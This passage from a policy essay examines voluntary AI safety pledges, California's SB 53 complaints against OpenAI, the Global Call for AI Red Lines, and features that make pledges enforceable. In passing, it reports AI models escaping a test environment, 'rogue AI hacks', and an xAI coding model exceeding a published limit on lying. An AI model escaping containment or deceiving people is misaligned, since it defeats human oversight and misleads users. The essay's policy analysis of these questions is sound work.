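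OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied. It had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach, and had put Astra in that framework's highest category for cyber risk. This is a reasonable answer on cyberattacks, but the Midas Project points out that the older framework has no category for loss of control. That omission matters because OpenAI's models escaped a test environment that year. The company may have assigned the tiers privately. The dispute would then be about what it had promised to publish.

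California does not appear to have resolved either complaint. At the end of September, Attorney General Rob Bonta subpoenaed OpenAI about the Hugging Face attack and similar incidents, and his office said it was also monitoring the industry's compliance with state law (California Department of Justice, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). The state is not known to have penalised anyone under SB 53. The attack fell outside SB 53, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), and Wiener called that a mistake.

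A fine of $1 million is also tiny for a company that spends billions on training. A formal finding that the company had broken its own safety rules would probably hurt it more, particularly if it was about to sell shares.

### Why vague promises are safer to make

Under all these methods, a company that makes precise promises is easier to fault than one that makes vague ones. The Midas Project could count the missing tiers because OpenAI had promised tiers. If the company had promised only to "consider relevant risks as appropriate", the same three reports would probably have complied. Critics could show that xAI's coding model exceeded a limit on lying because xAI had published the limit as a number. Courts reinforce this pattern when they dismiss general claims, such as "safety is our priority", as sales talk that no reasonable person would rely on.

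Suppose a precise pledge brings a company goodwill worth 10 and a vague one brings 9, because few people read the text. If the precise pledge also carries a 20% chance of a penalty and bad publicity that together do 10 worth of harm, its expected value is 10 − 2 = 8. The company does better with the vague pledge, even if it intends to behave well. Holding companies to their pledges can therefore lead them to make vaguer ones next time.

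Lawmakers can counter this by setting a minimum for what a framework must contain, so that a company can't escape its duties by writing less. California has not yet settled how much detail it will expect. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) lists this among the choices the state faces in implementing SB 53, which lets companies design their own safety practices and makes the government responsible for verifying their claims. Customers and journalists could also help by giving less credit for vague promises. In the example, the company would prefer the precise pledge if the vague one earned it less than 8.

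### The call for red lines

Some advocates want governments to set the limits, so that companies can't choose convenient ones. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, launched on 22 September 2025, urges governments to agree on clear and verifiable limits by the end of 2026, with "robust enforcement mechanisms". It asks them to build on companies' voluntary commitments and hold every advanced developer to shared thresholds, which would in effect replace those that companies set for themselves under the Seoul pledge.

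More than 200 prominent people and 70 organisations signed, according to The Verge. The signatories included the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba and Anthropic's chief information security officer, Jason Clinton. Zaremba and Clinton signed as individuals, so their signatures are not promises by OpenAI or Anthropic, but critics can fairly ask whether either company supports what its senior staff want.

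The call doesn't prescribe a list of red lines. The encyclopedia entry *Global call for AI red lines* gives possible examples, such as AI systems that copy themselves without human control, lethal autonomous weapons and the use of AI in nuclear warfare. It also notes that the campaign wants an independent organisation to implement the agreement. Leaving the list open probably made it easier to gather signatures, but it also postponed the hardest negotiation.

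The demand also contains some tension, because the campaign asks for a "political agreement", and such agreements are usually soft law, so enforcement would have to come from elsewhere. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, from an earlier group of scientists, suggested that each country register large models and training runs, and make access to its market depend on whether a developer's home country had rules that met a global standard. A developer whose own government refused to regulate could then lose customers abroad.

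With less than four weeks left, governments have announced no such agreement. Neither the autonomous weapons talks nor Britain's proposed compact is due to produce a text in time.

### Pledges that are harder to use for safety-washing

Five features would make a pledge harder to exploit: wording precise enough for an outsider to identify a breach, verification by someone the company doesn't control, fixed dates for reports, a stated plan for making the pledge law, and a promise not to lobby against that plan. The table shows which of these features each pledge has, and includes the European carmakers' agreement for comparison.

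| Pledge | Precise wording | Outside verification | Reporting dates | Path into law | Promise not to lobby against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | Partly | No | No | Partly: lasts until similar regulations take effect | No |
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | No | No | No | No | No |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | On procedure, not on thresholds | No | One, for publishing frameworks | No | No |
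| EU Code of Practice, 2025 | Partly | Yes, with exceptions | Yes | Already tied to the AI Act | No |
| Joint Commitment, 2026 | No | Yes, by auditors the companies hire | Yes, from December 2026 | No | No |
| Carmakers' agreement, 1998 | Yes | Yes, by official monitoring | Yes | No: offered as a substitute for law | No |

The carmakers' agreement had the first three features and still helped to delay a law. But because it set a numerical target and a deadline, the European makers' failure was obvious enough to prompt binding targets. The Seoul deadline had a smaller effect, letting anyone identify the companies that had published no framework.

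The Joint Commitment improves on Seoul by requiring audits, but its wording is vague. OpenAI's Chris Lehane said that the companies would have to make it "more specific" to carry it out (Duball, in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*). The audits' usefulness will also depend on what the auditors can see. Duball reports that OpenAI fired three safety employees for allegedly sharing confidential information with independent evaluators. OpenAI said they had mishandled sensitive material, which may be true. A pledge could prevent such disputes by specifying what evaluators may see and publish.

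Free Press Journal's *Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety Accord* (2026) notes that the accord leaves room for federal legislation. Setting out a path to such legislation would go further. For example, the signatories could agree that if any of them misses an audit deadline, all of them will support a law that makes the audits compulsory.

None of these pledges commits signatories not to lobby against such a law. A blanket promise would be unwise, because companies know things that legislators need to hear, and some bills are badly drafted. A narrower promise would let signatories propose changes to a bill's wording but bar them from opposing efforts to make their own commitments enforceable. It would also have to cover lobbying through trade associations and political committees, or a company could keep its promise while paying others to lobby.
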